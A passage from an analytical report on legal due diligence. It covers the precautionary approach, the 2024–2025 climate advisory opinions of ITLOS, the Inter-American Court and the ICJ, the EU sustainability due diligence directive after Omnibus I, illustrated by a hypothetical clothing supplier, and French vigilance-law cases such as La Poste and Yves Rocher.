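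The Rio Declaration is not binding, but the seabed mining regulations turned its precautionary approach into an obligation. The chamber also held that precaution is part of a sponsor's general duty of due diligence, even outside those regulations. A sponsor breaches that duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when evidence on the extent of the possible damage is insufficient. The chamber found the same link in the tribunal's 1999 southern bluefin tuna case, which Australia and New Zealand brought against Japan. The tribunal could not settle the scientific dispute over the fish stock but still considered conservation measures urgent.

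In 2025 the International Court of Justice adopted the chamber's reasoning. The Court also requires states to seek the scientific information they need to judge how likely and how serious a harm is. A state therefore cannot reduce its obligations by declining to investigate. Without this requirement, governments would be as tempted to do so as the firms in Coglianese and Lazer's model. However, if a state lacks the capacity to obtain the information or act on it, its failure to take preventive measures may not be a breach.

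Precaution is clearer about when a state must begin to act than about how far it must go. If early studies suggest that dust from seabed mining might kill fish over a wide area, the sponsoring state may not ignore them, but Principle 15 does not specify whether it should order more research, limit the area mined or forbid mining. The words "cost-effective" leave room for argument about all three. The principle also does not oblige a state to prove that its project is safe. In Pulp Mills, the court accepted that precaution could be relevant to interpreting the river treaty, but it refused to reverse the burden of proof, so Argentina still had to produce evidence of pollution, which it could not do.

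### Three opinions on climate change

Between May 2024 and July 2025, three international courts applied the duty of due diligence to climate change, each under a different body of law. Their advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments do, but Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes the International Court of Justice's opinion as authoritative guidance on existing obligations.

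The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) gave the first international advisory opinion on climate change on 21 May 2024, at the request of a group of small island states. It treated greenhouse gas emissions as a source of marine pollution under the Law of the Sea Convention, so states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control this pollution. The tribunal called the standard of due diligence "stringent" because the emissions threaten serious and irreversible harm to the sea, as IISD's *ITLOS Clarifies State Obligations Under UNCLOS in Relation to Climate Change* reports. A state must have laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and must be vigilant enough to make them work. It must choose its measures through an "objective assessment" that takes account of science, international standards and its own capabilities, according to Fietta's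 *ITLOS delivers unanimous advisory opinion on obligations of UNCLOS Parties*. Those standards include the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The tribunal considered only the obligations themselves, not the consequences of a breach, as EJIL: Talk!'s *"Stringent Due Diligence", Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States* notes.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights adopted its advisory opinion OC-32/25 on 29 May 2025 and published it on 3 July. Chile and Colombia had requested it in January 2023, when both were suffering from droughts, floods and wildfires, according to Verfassungsblog's *Climate Change and the Environment at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*. Celorio (2025), in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*, says it established a standard of "enhanced due diligence" for the climate emergency. States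 must base their diligence on scientific evidence and adopt effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage and the human rights violations that follow. Linklaters' *Inter-American Court of Human Rights delivers advisory opinion on the obligations* also lists specific duties to protect vulnerable groups, who may suffer much more from the damage. The older duty applied between neighbouring states, so a government that protected other countries but left its own poorest districts exposed to floods could satisfy the rule in Trail Smelter and still fail to meet the court's standard.

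The International Court of Justice followed on 23 July 2025 with an advisory opinion that, according to ASIL, was only the fifth unanimous one in its nearly 80 years. The court, too, described the standard as stringent, and explained what it requires of the national plans that states file under the Paris Agreement. A state must do its utmost to make its plan reflect its highest possible ambition. Each plan must demand more than the last, and all the plans together must be capable of meeting the 1.5°C goal. The state must then make its best efforts to carry out the plan. Under customary law, states also need rules designed to achieve deep, rapid and sustained cuts in emissions, with monitoring and enforcement. They should assess the climate effects of particularly significant new projects, possibly including downstream effects, such as the emissions from burning the oil a new field produces.

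Unlike ITLOS, the International Court of Justice also addressed the consequences of a breach, and its conclusion resembles the one in Pulp Mills. A state can be responsible for failing to take care even if no one can trace damage to that failure. To obtain compensation, however, an injured state must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its loss. The court conceded that this link is more tenuous for climate change than for local pollution, but it rejected the argument that the link is impossible to prove and left the question to be decided case by case.

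### How the duty reaches companies

The three opinions address companies' conduct through the state's duty to regulate them, and none makes a company answerable to another state. ITLOS considered this duty particularly relevant where private parties carry out most of the activities in question. The International Court of Justice said that the wrongful act is the government's own failure to limit emissions with due diligence, whoever produces them. This answers the argument that a government is not responsible for its oil producers' emissions because international law does not normally treat a company's conduct as the state's own. The court said that decisions such as granting fossil fuel exploration licences or subsidies may amount to a failure of due diligence.

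The Inter-American Court addressed companies' conduct more directly, but according to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, its approach still depends mainly on holding states accountable when they do not adequately regulate and oversee third parties.

The duties in these opinions reach companies only through states, which is a weakness. If a government fails to regulate an oil company, other states may be able to act against the government, but the company has broken no duty that the opinions impose. National courts decide whether a company itself owes such a duty, as in the Dutch litigation against Shell.

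### Whether so flexible a standard gives guidance

A minister may find it hard to work out from this standard what the law will require next year, because the answer depends on the danger, the state of science, the available technology and the country's means, all of which change. The Seabed Disputes Chamber admitted that the content of due diligence "may not easily be described in precise terms". An opinion article in The Hindu similarly criticized the ITLOS climate opinion, describing the duty to cut emissions as "very general" even though the tribunal had called the standard stringent.

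The International Court of Justice acknowledged that the standard may be complex to apply, but said that its elements still provide guidance and that whether a state has met them "should be determined objectively". An objective test prevents a government from being the sole judge of its own efforts, but it doesn't specify what the government should do.

The procedural steps that due diligence requires are fairly definite. Uruguay could have known before it issued the permits that it had to inform the river commission, and it lost on that point. Treaties, technical norms and even non-binding decisions by states also help define adequate care. A fixed rule would be clearer but would become outdated. If the seabed rules had permanently specified one technology, sponsors could have kept using it after scientists had found something safer.

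How well this works depends on the subject. Climate change is unusual in having both an agreed temperature goal and regular scientific assessments from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The court could set a general standard because it considered the risk "indisputably established". Even so, no government can calculate its own share of the cuts from the opinion. The test is whether all the plans together can meet the goal, and the court refers to past emissions, development and national circumstances without giving a formula. A state has far less guidance where scientists disagree and no treaty sets a target, as with the most advanced AI models. The rules on pollution of the River Uruguay were weak even though the hazard was familiar, and Cariboni considered that weakness the clearest lesson of the judgment.

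Regulators can specify some of what the courts leave open. The International Seabed Authority, which administers deep-sea mining, has listed the exploration activities that need an impact assessment beforehand. Its rules also provide for two reference zones, one to show the effects of mining and one left undisturbed for comparison. A sponsoring state that follows these rules knows what to measure, though it still has to exercise judgement.

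## What the EU directive requires, step by step

International environmental law lets each government decide how to regulate the companies on its territory, but the EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive removes much of that choice for EU member states. They must pass laws requiring large companies to carry out due diligence in a set series of steps. The steps come from the Guiding Principles and from later guidance by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which extended them to the environment. The directive adds deadlines, definitions and a supervisory authority in each country.

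The EU adopted the directive in 2024 and has amended it twice. The first amendment, in April 2025, only postponed its deadlines, while the second, Omnibus I, cut the duties themselves. EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU, in which national governments vote, approved Omnibus I on 24 February 2026. It took effect on 18 March. The current duties are in the consolidated text of that date, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and none of them binds a company yet.

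### Which companies, and from when

An EU company falls under the directive if it has more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion. For a non-EU company, only turnover within the EU counts, and the threshold is also €1.5 billion. A parent company that is too small on its own still qualifies if its group exceeds the thresholds. Franchisors and licensors of a common brand qualify at a turnover above €275 million if they also earn more than €75 million in royalties. In every case, the company must meet the conditions for two financial years in a row.

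Before Omnibus I, the thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million, according to the April 2025 consolidated text of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The largest companies would also have started a year before the rest, but now all of them start together. Member states must pass their laws by 26 July 2028 and apply them from 26 July 2029, but the reporting duty begins with financial years starting in 2030.

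Suppose a clothing company based in Lisbon has 8,000 employees and a turnover of €2 billion. One of its 300 direct suppliers is a shirt factory outside the EU with 200 workers. The factory's manager locks the fire exits during shifts to stop theft, and the wiring is old. The clothing company buys a fifth of the factory's shirts and does not yet know about the exits. (With 3,000 employees it would have had duties under the earlier text and would have none now.)

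The factory belongs to the company's chain of activities, which covers everyone who helps produce its goods, including the mill that weaves the cloth and the farm that grows the cotton. After production, the chain includes only businesses that distribute, transport or store the shirts on the company's behalf, not the customers who buy them.

The directive defines adverse impacts mainly through an annex of rights, prohibitions and environmental treaties. Unlike the Guiding Principles, which cover all internationally recognised human rights, it covers the rights listed in the annex, plus others in the treaties it names if a company can abuse them directly and could reasonably have foreseen the risk. Locked exits clearly count as an adverse impact, since the annex includes the right to life and safe and healthy working conditions.

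### What makes a measure appropriate

Recital 19 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explains what kind of duty the directive is meant to impose. (Recitals give the reasons for an EU law and help courts interpret it.) Companies need not "guarantee, in all circumstances, that adverse impacts will never occur", or that those impacts will stop. The recital's example is harm that results from state intervention. If a government forces people to pick cotton, a European buyer may be unable to end the practice whatever it does. For this reason, "the main obligations in this Directive should be obligations of means".

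The word "main" allows for other kinds of duty. For example, a company must have a complaints procedure and must have reviewed its policy within the last 24 months, and it has either done these things or not. These duties resemble a state's duty to file a climate plan under the Paris Agreement, which also requires a definite act.

The directive's central duties are to identify, prevent and end adverse impacts, and a company must take "appropriate measures" to fulfil them. Under Article 3(1)(o), a measure is appropriate if it is "capable of achieving the objectives of due diligence by effectively addressing adverse impacts", commensurate with how severe and how likely the impact is, and "reasonably available to the company" given the circumstances of the case.

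A measure can meet the condition about effectiveness even if it fails, as long as it was capable of working. Suppose the clothing company pays for doors that open only from the inside and set off an alarm, and the manager secretly chains them shut. The doors may still have been an appropriate measure. Suppose instead that the company had only sent the manager a form asking him to confirm that the exits were open. A manager who locks exits to stop theft is unlikely to admit it to a customer, so the form was never capable of getting them unlocked. The company would have failed in its duty even if no fire ever broke out. On this wording, the directive requires adequate care, and completing a procedure isn't enough.

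How much care a company must take depends on both the severity and the likelihood of the harm, and the definition does not rank one above the other. The UN guide to the Principles is firmer, stating that a low probability does not offset a high severity. Under the directive, a company could argue that an unlikely disaster justifies only modest spending. That argument would be weak for fire exits, which cost almost nothing to unlock, but stronger if the only good precaution were expensive.

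The conditions can also conflict. Rebuilding the factory might be the only way to make it safe, but might cost more than a customer with a fifth of the orders could reasonably be expected to pay. No measure would then satisfy the whole definition. Articles 10 and 11 partly address this by requiring a company to mitigate what it cannot prevent and, as a last resort, to suspend its purchases. Recital 19 adds that one should consider whether the company could increase its influence, so the company cannot treat its fifth of the orders as the limit of what it can achieve.

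### The process from policy to priorities

Articles 7 to 16 set out the process. Companies have to consult people and receive complaints throughout, so the steps do not run strictly in sequence.

| Step | Input | Action | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (Article 7) | Consultation with employees | Build due diligence into policies and risk management | A due diligence policy with a code of conduct |
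| Identification (Article 8) | Reasonably available information, then facts about the riskiest areas | Scope general areas, then assess the riskiest in depth | A list of actual and potential impacts |
| Prioritisation (Article 9) | The list of impacts | Rank them, if the company cannot tackle all of them at once | An order of work |
| Prevention and correction (Articles 10 and 11) | The ranked impacts, and the company's role and influence | Plan, invest, seek contract terms, change buying practices; suspend as a last resort | Action plans with deadlines, and checks on suppliers |
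| Remediation (Article 12) | Harm that the company caused or jointly caused | Restore the victims' position as far as possible | Repair or compensation |
| Engagement (Article 13) | Relevant information for the people affected | Consult them at set stages | Evidence for the assessment and the plans |
| Complaints (Article 14) | Complaints and notifications | Examine them and respond | A decision with reasons, and action on well-founded complaints |
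| Monitoring (Article 15) | Indicators and signs of change | Assess whether the measures are adequate and effective | Updated policy and measures |
| Reporting (Article 16) | Impacts found and measures taken | Publish them | An annual statement |

The clothing company first consults its employees and their representatives on a due diligence policy. The policy must describe the company's approach to due diligence and how it will carry it out, and must include a code of conduct for the company, its subsidiaries and its business partners. The code might forbid locking any exit while people are in the building. The company must also integrate due diligence into its other relevant policies. For instance, if its buyers earn bonuses only for low prices, it would need to look at how it sets those bonuses. It must review the due diligence policy at least every 24 months. Omnibus I did not change this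 step.

Article 8 then divides the search for impacts into two stages. In the first, the scoping exercise, the company considers the country, the sector and the kind of supplier to identify general areas of its business and its chain of activities where harm is most likely and most severe. Press reports of factory fires and a shortage of labour inspectors might lead it to pick out sewing in the factory's country. It does not have to examine the factory itself until the second stage, the in-depth assessment of the areas it has picked out.

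Omnibus I changed both stages. The earlier text required companies to "map" their operations and those of their partners. Companies now scope general areas "based solely on reasonably available information". In the in-depth assessment, a company may now request information from a business partner only where necessary. If the partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, as the factory does, the company may ask only if it also cannot reasonably obtain the information by other means. Where several areas are equally risky, the company may start with those that involve its direct suppliers.

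The company must first try sources other than the factory, such as a trade union, an industry database or an earlier inspection report. These are unlikely to show whether someone locked a particular door this morning, so the company may then ask the factory. The directive does not specify whether a visit by the company's inspectors counts as a request for information.

The limits address a real complaint, since a small factory with forty customers can receive forty different questionnaires, and the time its manager spends on them does not help the workers. The restriction on scoping is harder to defend. Unreported abuses leave little available information, so a region with no journalists or unions may look safer than one where both are active. A careful company can avoid this mistake because weak law enforcement is itself one of the risk factors and is usually public knowledge. But a company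 that prefers not to know about abuses now has an easier excuse. Articles 10 and 11 discourage deliberate ignorance by extending to impacts that a company "should have" identified. However, what it should have identified now depends on a search that starts from information already available.

The assessment finds the locked exits, and also that three other suppliers fail to pay 900 workers for overtime. If the company cannot deal with everything at once, Article 9 lets it rank the problems by severity and likelihood. Severity has the same elements as in the Guiding Principles, extended to the environment. The Principles put the most severe harm first, but the directive has a company begin with impacts that are both most severe and most likely. It does not explain what to do when the two criteria conflict, as they do here. The company would still do well to start with the exits, since old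 wiring makes a fire quite likely.

Omnibus I added a rule that an authority may not fine a company merely because it has not yet dealt with a less significant impact, provided the company set its priorities in accordance with Article 9. This removes a reason to spread effort thinly over every problem, but the company must still deal with the overtime within a reasonable time.

### Prevention and correction plans

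Article 10 covers harm that might happen and Article 11 harm that is already happening. The factory falls under both, because a fire could kill workers and they already lack the safe conditions that the annex protects. The two articles require nearly the same measures, so the overlap makes little practical difference.

When choosing its measures, the company must consider who causes the harm, where in the chain it occurs, and how much the company can influence the partner responsible. It must then take the following measures where relevant.

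- If the problem is complex, it must draw up an action plan with clear deadlines and with indicators of improvement. Unlocking a door needs no plan, but replacing the wiring of a four-storey building does. The plan might give the factory a week to remove the locks and four months for the wiring, and measure how many exits were open on unannounced visits.
- It must seek contractual assurances that the factory will follow the code of conduct and, where necessary, the plan, and that it will obtain similar promises from its own suppliers. The company must also verify that the factory keeps its promises. It may use independent verifiers for this.
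- It must make any necessary investments, and change its own business where that contributes to the problem. If it often alters orders at short notice, the factory may run night shifts with tired staff and overloaded machines.
- It must support small and medium-sized partners, which probably include a factory of 200 workers. The support can be training, and must extend to money, such as a cheap loan or guaranteed orders, if the cost of the wiring would threaten the factory's survival. The company also bears the cost of independent verification at such a partner.
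- It must work with others where relevant, within the limits of competition law. The customers who buy the remaining four-fifths of the shirts are the obvious candidates.

Contracts have no special status in the list. A company that only obtained a promise from the factory would have taken one of the listed measures, and would still have to show that its measures as a whole could get the exits opened. Critics doubt whether contracts and audits achieve much in practice.

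If these measures aren't enough, the company may also seek assurances from indirect partners. Suppose the factory sends some shirts to a workshop that sews on the buttons, and the workshop also locks its doors. The clothing company has no contract with the workshop. It may ask for one with promises about the exits, but it doesn't have to. Omnibus I didn't change any of these measures.

### Suspension as a last resort

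Suppose the manager takes the money for the wiring, signs the contract and goes on locking the exits. The ordinary measures have failed, so the last-resort duties apply. The company must not enter into new business with the factory or expand its existing business there. If the law governing the contract allows it, the company must suspend its purchases of the shirts concerned until someone has dealt with the danger. It must also adopt an enhanced action plan without undue delay if the plan has a reasonable chance of success. Member states must make suspension possible in contracts governed by their own law, but they cannot do so for contracts governed by the law of the factory's country.

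Before suspending, the company must assess whether the loss of orders would foreseeably do manifestly more severe harm than the locked exits. If so, it need not suspend, but it must be ready to justify that decision to the authority, keep monitoring the factory and reconsider periodically. If it does suspend, it must give reasonable notice and try to limit the effects, for example on the wages of the 200 workers.

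Under the text of April 2025, the company would have had to terminate the relationship for the activities concerned if the impact was severe and an enhanced plan had failed or never had a reasonable chance of success. The risk of death in a fire would clearly have counted as severe. Omnibus I deleted the duty to terminate. It also dropped the requirement that an enhanced plan contain "a specific and appropriate timeline", and added a sentence that protects the company from fines and liability merely for continuing to engage with the factory, as long as the company can reasonably expect the enhanced plan to succeed.

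The Guiding Principles offer some support for this change, since they never made departure automatic because leaving can also harm the workers. A suspension preserves the relationship and gives the manager business to win back. But the earlier text already excused a company from terminating if doing so would cause manifestly more severe harm. The deletion mainly helps companies in the remaining cases, where leaving would have been better for the people at risk or at least no worse.

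The practical effect is also uncertain. The duty to suspend lasts "until the impact is addressed". If the manager never gives in, the factory gets no more orders, which is little different from ending the relationship. But the new protection covers a company that is "continuing to engage" with its partner, and the text does not specify whether that includes continuing to buy. If it does, a company could keep buying the shirts for as long as it can produce a plan with some prospect of success, even if the plan has no end date.

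### Remediation

Before the exits are open, a small fire breaks out and two workers suffer burns. Article 12 requires the clothing company to provide remediation if it caused the harm, alone or jointly with the factory. If the factory alone caused the harm, the company may help voluntarily and may use its influence to make the factory pay.

The article makes a distinction similar to the one in the Guiding Principles between "contributing" to harm and being "directly linked" to it, though it does not use those terms. A company can cause harm jointly through "acts or omissions". If the clothing company had changed its order late and the fire began in a machine running overnight to meet the deadline, the workers could argue that the two businesses caused their injuries together. It is harder to decide whether the company's failure to check the factory would count as such an omission. That question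 also arises under the Principles, and the directive does not settle it.

Remediation means putting the workers in the position they would have been in without the fire, or as near to it as possible. The company's share of remediation is proportionate to its part in the harm. Unlike the duties to identify and prevent, the duty in Article 12 includes no test of whether the company took appropriate measures. Read alone, Article 12 comes close to a duty of result that begins once the company has caused harm, which fits Ruggie and Sherman's view that remedy depends on involvement and not on diligence. But Article 11 lists remediation among the appropriate measures for ending an impact, so a court could read it as a duty of means. Omnibus I did not change Article 12. National law governs whether the workers can sue for damages.

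### Engagement and complaints

Article 13 requires the company to consult the relevant people when it gathers information on impacts, draws up its action plans and decides on remediation. These include the factory's workers, who are well placed to know whether the exits are locked. The company must give the people it consults useful information, remove obstacles that keep them from taking part and protect them from retaliation. At the factory, this might mean meeting the workers away from the building, in their own language and without the manager. The people consulted may ask for more information, and the company must justify any refusal in writing. If it cannot consult them properly, it must also consult experts.

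Omnibus I narrowed both when companies must consult stakeholders and who counts as a stakeholder. Companies no longer have to consult anyone when deciding whether to suspend a business relationship or when choosing monitoring indicators. The definition of stakeholders no longer includes consumers, environmental organisations or national human rights institutions. It now covers workers, their unions, and people or communities whose rights or interests the company's business could directly affect, along with their legitimate representatives.

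Cutting the requirement to consult on suspension is hard to reconcile with the comparison of harms. The company still has to judge whether stopping its orders would hurt people more than the locked exits do, and the people best able to answer are the 200 workers who would lose their wages or keep working behind the locks. A sensible company will ask them anyway, but the directive no longer requires it, so a company that has already decided to stay or leave can skip the consultation.

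Article 14 lets the workers raise a problem without waiting for the company to act. People who are affected by an impact, or have good reason to fear they will be, may complain to the clothing company. So may their representatives and the unions of workers in the chain of activities. Experienced environmental organisations may complain about environmental harm. Complainants are entitled to a reasoned answer and, if the impact is severe, a meeting with company representatives at an appropriate level. The company must also provide a separate channel through which anyone with information can notify it anonymously or confidentially.

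If a seamstress complains about the exits and her complaint is well founded, the law treats the company as having identified the danger, and the company must then act under Articles 10 to 12, even if its scoping exercise had focused on another country. Complaints can therefore reveal some of the dangers that the company's own search missed. They work only if workers have heard of a company in Lisbon, can reach it and trust it with their names. Omnibus I left the complaints procedure intact.

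### Monitoring and reporting

Suppose the company has succeeded in getting the exits opened and the wiring replaced by early 2030. Article 15 still requires it to assess periodically whether its measures are adequate and effective. Omnibus I extended the maximum interval between these assessments from 12 months to five years.

Despite the longer interval, the company must carry out an assessment without undue delay after a significant change, and whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that new risks have arisen. Omnibus I also requires one when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the measures no longer work. If a new manager starts locking the exits in 2031 and a worker reports it, the company cannot wait until 2035. The weakness is that the new rule relies for up to five years on news reaching the company, whereas a yearly assessment could discover a problem that nobody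 had mentioned. The separate duty to verify a supplier's contractual promises offers some protection, but it has no fixed interval.

Finally, Article 16 requires the company to publish an annual statement about its due diligence on its website. The European Commission must specify the contents by 31 March 2029, two years later than originally planned. Companies that have to publish a sustainability report under EU accounting law are exempt. Those rules now apply to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, so the clothing company will normally report under them instead. In either case, it must keep evidence of its due diligence for at least five years, which matters if an authority later asks what it knew about the factory.

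### The deleted climate plan

The directive also used to contain a duty separate from these steps. Article 22 required each company to adopt and carry out a plan to make its business compatible with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. The company had to use its "best efforts", so this too was a duty of conduct. The plan needed targets for 2030 and for every five years up to 2050, an explanation of the investments behind them, and a yearly update. The clothing company's plan would have covered, for example, the energy its mills use and the fuel its shipments burn.

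Omnibus I deleted the article. The remaining duties do not replace it, because they deal with the specific impacts listed in the annex, which does not include the Paris Agreement. Seven months earlier, the International Court of Justice had advised that states must exercise due diligence in regulating private emissions. The EU is not necessarily in breach, since it has other climate laws, but it gave up a rule aimed at a large company's whole business.

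### The reasons for the cuts and the objections

Omnibus I was meant to simplify the requirements and "boost EU competitiveness", according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. In recital 37 of Omnibus I, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the legislators justify the narrower scope by citing *The future of European competitiveness*, a report that called the due diligence framework "a major source of regulatory burden". They add that the very largest companies have the most influence over their suppliers, the greatest impact on people and the environment, and the most resources for doing due diligence well.

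Part of this argument is persuasive. A customer that places a fifth of a factory's orders can achieve more than one that places a fiftieth, and an overstretched company may only send out forms. But recital 37 contains no estimate of what the duties would have cost a company with 2,000 employees. The directive had also adjusted the burden to each company already, because a measure is appropriate only if it is reasonably available to the company.

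The main objection to the narrower scope is that a company's size is a poor guide to the danger it poses, and the Guiding Principles apply to businesses of every size. A software company with 6,000 employees may have fewer dangerous suppliers than a minerals trader with 300. Recital 37 assumes that impact grows with size, which is at most true on average. The narrower scope also weakens the large companies still covered. If the factory's other customers have between 1,000 and 5,000 employees, the clothing company loses partners that would have had the same legal reason to press for open exits.

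The Commission must review the directive by July 2031, a year later than originally planned, when the rules will have applied for only two years. It must consider whether to return to the thresholds of 1,000 employees and €450 million and whether to include companies in high-risk sectors.

Article 4 forbids national due diligence rules that diverge from certain provisions of the directive, and Omnibus I extends the list of those provisions. The list used to cover only the core duties to identify, prevent and end impacts. It now also includes prioritisation, the detailed measures, complaints, monitoring and reporting. Recital 38 justifies this on the grounds that fragmented rules create uncertainty and unnecessary burden. A company that sells in twenty countries has an interest in following one set of rules. But Article 4 also prevents a country that considers monitoring every five years too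 infrequent from requiring it every year. Countries that already had due diligence laws may narrow them to match the directive.

A member state may still adopt stricter rules for specific products, services or situations, such as the import of a particular mineral, but not for a whole sector. The list in Article 4 also omits the paragraphs on suspension, so on that wording a country could still require companies under its jurisdiction to end relationships with dangerous suppliers.

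### The Commission's guidelines

How the directive works in practice will depend largely on guidelines that do not yet exist. Article 19 requires the Commission to explain how companies should identify and prioritise impacts, change their purchasing practices, leave a supplier responsibly and provide remediation. These guidelines, together with guidance on risk factors and sources of data, are due by 26 July 2027. Guidelines on sharing information and on how affected people can take part are due a year later. Model contract clauses, which companies may use voluntarily, are also due in July 2027.

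The Commission opened a public consultation on 12 June 2026. It planned to adopt a set of guidelines in the first quarter of 2027, according to Covington's *European Commission Seeks Public Input on CSDDD Guidelines* (2026). The consultation was due to end on 24 July, but the European Commission's *EU Commission runs consultation on CSDDD implementation guidelines* (2026) gives a closing date of 14 August. The Commission described its questionnaire as a way to "pre-consult stakeholders" and collect evidence, according to Jones Day's *EU Commission Opens Consultation on Key CSDDD Guidelines*, so respondents had no draft to comment on. Linklaters' *EU CSDDD Commission consults on implementation guidelines* expects the Commission to publish drafts before adopting the final versions.

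Respondents want different things from the guidelines. Jones Day, a law firm that advises companies, expects the guidelines to be crucial because the directive states its requirements in very broad terms. Eurosif (2026), which promotes sustainable investment, wants them to preserve the risk-based approach and keep the directive in line with international due diligence standards. Detailed guidance can conflict with a risk-based approach. A detailed list of accepted measures would tell the clothing company exactly what to do about the factory, but the company might then follow the list without checking whether the exits are open.

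## How a breach is established and what follows from it

The Commission's guidelines will advise companies, but supervisory authorities and courts will decide whether a company has met its duty. They could check only that a plan exists, judge whether the plan and the measures were good enough, or ask whether the harm stopped. The directive's definition of appropriate measures points to the second approach. But national rules under the directive will not apply until July 2029, so the evidence on how judges handle such duties comes from existing national law, mainly France's.

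### La Poste and the inadequate plan

France's 2017 vigilance law covers companies that, with their subsidiaries, have at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish a vigilance plan and carry it out effectively. The plan has five parts: a map that identifies, analyses and ranks risks; regular assessments of subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers; action to reduce risks and prevent serious harm; an alert mechanism; and a system for monitoring whether the measures work. Anyone who wants a court to order improvements must first give the company formal notice.

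The postal union SUD PTT followed this procedure against La Poste, the French postal group. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered La Poste to improve four of the five parts of its plan, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the order on 17 June 2025. The appeal judgment, *Arrêt du 17 juin 2025* (Cour d’appel de Paris, 2025), explains in unusual detail what makes a plan inadequate.

La Poste has published seven plans since 2018, so nobody disputed that a plan existed. The company argued that a broad description covers every form a risk can take, and that listing risk factors would reveal confidential information. The judges found the risk map too general because it described risks to human rights, safety and the environment without indicating how serious each was. The map also rated most risks as minor in France and largely under control abroad, but these ratings already took La Poste's precautions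 into account, so a reader could not tell how dangerous an activity would be if those precautions failed. The court held that a map can be brief but must be precise, and must show the most serious risks separately from the measures against them.

La Poste had also objected that a ranking should reflect how likely a harm is, not just how grave. The court called gravity the decisive criterion, citing Principle 24 of the Guiding Principles. But it did not exclude likelihood, since it expected the map to show where harm is both most likely and most severe.

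The weak map also undermined the supplier assessments. La Poste sent suppliers an online questionnaire, had an expert audit the documents of those that scored badly or had priority, and then inspected them on site. The court rejected these checks because they did not follow from any ranking of risks. For example, La Poste checked its subcontractors' drivers for valid licences and alcohol, but its map did not mention traffic offences. The map listed forced labour and child labour but left out undeclared work, which the case file showed to be a significant risk.

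The monitoring report had a similar fault. It gave figures on sick leave, women in management, vehicle emissions and the number of supplier audits. Chambers' *Environmental Law 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, summarises the ruling as saying that general indicators unconnected to the mapped risks are not enough.

The burden of proof decided the claim about the alert mechanism. The law requires a company to draw up this mechanism together with the representative unions. The court took this to mean exchanging information and proposals before designing it, not just asking for comments on a finished draft. La Poste produced invitations to three meetings and some slides, but no minutes. It argued that nobody had asked for minutes and that the law did not require any. The court held that La Poste had to prove the dialogue had taken place, which it could not do. La Poste therefore bore the risk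 of its own incomplete records, whereas a patient suing under a duty of means bears the risk of the doctor's.

The union needed no inside information to challenge the risk map either, because the plan was public and anyone reading it could see the defects. Published plans therefore help claimants, but an outsider will find it much harder to prove that an adequate-looking plan was poorly carried out.

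The ruling concerns whether the plan was adequate, not what it achieved, and leaves open whether La Poste did enough about the risks it faced. The lower court had refused to order measures against undeclared work and harassment, or to make La Poste end contracts with subcontractors that used undeclared labour. The union did not appeal those refusals, so the Court of Appeal never examined the part of the plan on preventive action, and its press release lists only the other four parts (Cour d’appel de Paris, 2025).

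SUD PTT gave formal notice in May 2021. Four years later, it had an order requiring La Poste to improve its plan, with no periodic penalty for delay. La Poste (2025) stated that the appeal judges had substantially corrected the lower court's reading of the law, and that it had already carried out the parts of the order it did not contest. Judges who reject a plan for being vague are reviewing its content as well as checking formalities. But these judges ordered only a revised plan, and the judgment does not show whether any subcontractor's employee is better off.

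### Yves Rocher and the first damages

The French law also makes a company compensate people for harm that proper vigilance would have avoided. A claimant therefore has to establish a breach, a loss, and a link between them.

The first award of damages came in a case about a Turkish subsidiary of the French cosmetics group Yves Rocher. According to Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026), the subsidiary dismissed 132 unionised employees between March and September 2018. After strikes and lawsuits, the parent carried out an internal audit, which led to a settlement with some of the dismissed employees. The Turkish union Petrol-Is, two French associations and 81 former employees then sued the parent in Paris.

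On 12 March 2026 the court granted part of the claim in the Yves Rocher case (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2026). According to World March of Women (2026), a campaign network that called the outcome a partial victory, most of the former employees got nothing because the court held their claims inadmissible under the settlement they had signed with the subsidiary in 2019. Clifford Chance describes the sums awarded as very limited. The company could still appeal when Gibson Dunn (2026) analysed the judgment.

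According to Bright, La Poste clarified what an adequate plan should contain, while Yves Rocher dealt with the consequences of falling short. The Yves Rocher court ruled on the parent's lack of care and the resulting damage. It did not impose a duty of result, under which the dismissals alone would have made the parent liable. The case was easier than most supply chain claims because the parent had owned a majority of the Turkish business since 2012. A customer that buys a fifth of a factory's shirts has much less control over whom the factory dismisses.

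### TotalEnergies and the obstacle of formal notice

Many vigilance claims fail before any judge considers the company's conduct. French courts initially rejected actions against the oil company TotalEnergies and against Vigie Groupe, formerly Suez, because the claimants had not given proper formal notice, as Morgan Lewis' *The First French Court Rulings on the Duty of Vigilance* (2024) reports. In June 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal let a climate claim against TotalEnergies go ahead. In these decisions the courts settled only whether they could hear the claims, and did not assess the companies' processes, the adequacy of their measures or the results.

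Formal notice is sensible because it lets a company repair its plan without a lawsuit. In a dispute over a wind farm in Mexico, court-ordered mediation gave the energy company EDF a similar opportunity. But companies usually publish a new plan every year, so the longer the preliminary arguments last, the more likely judges are to assess a plan the company has already replaced.

### Shell: a result ordered and withdrawn

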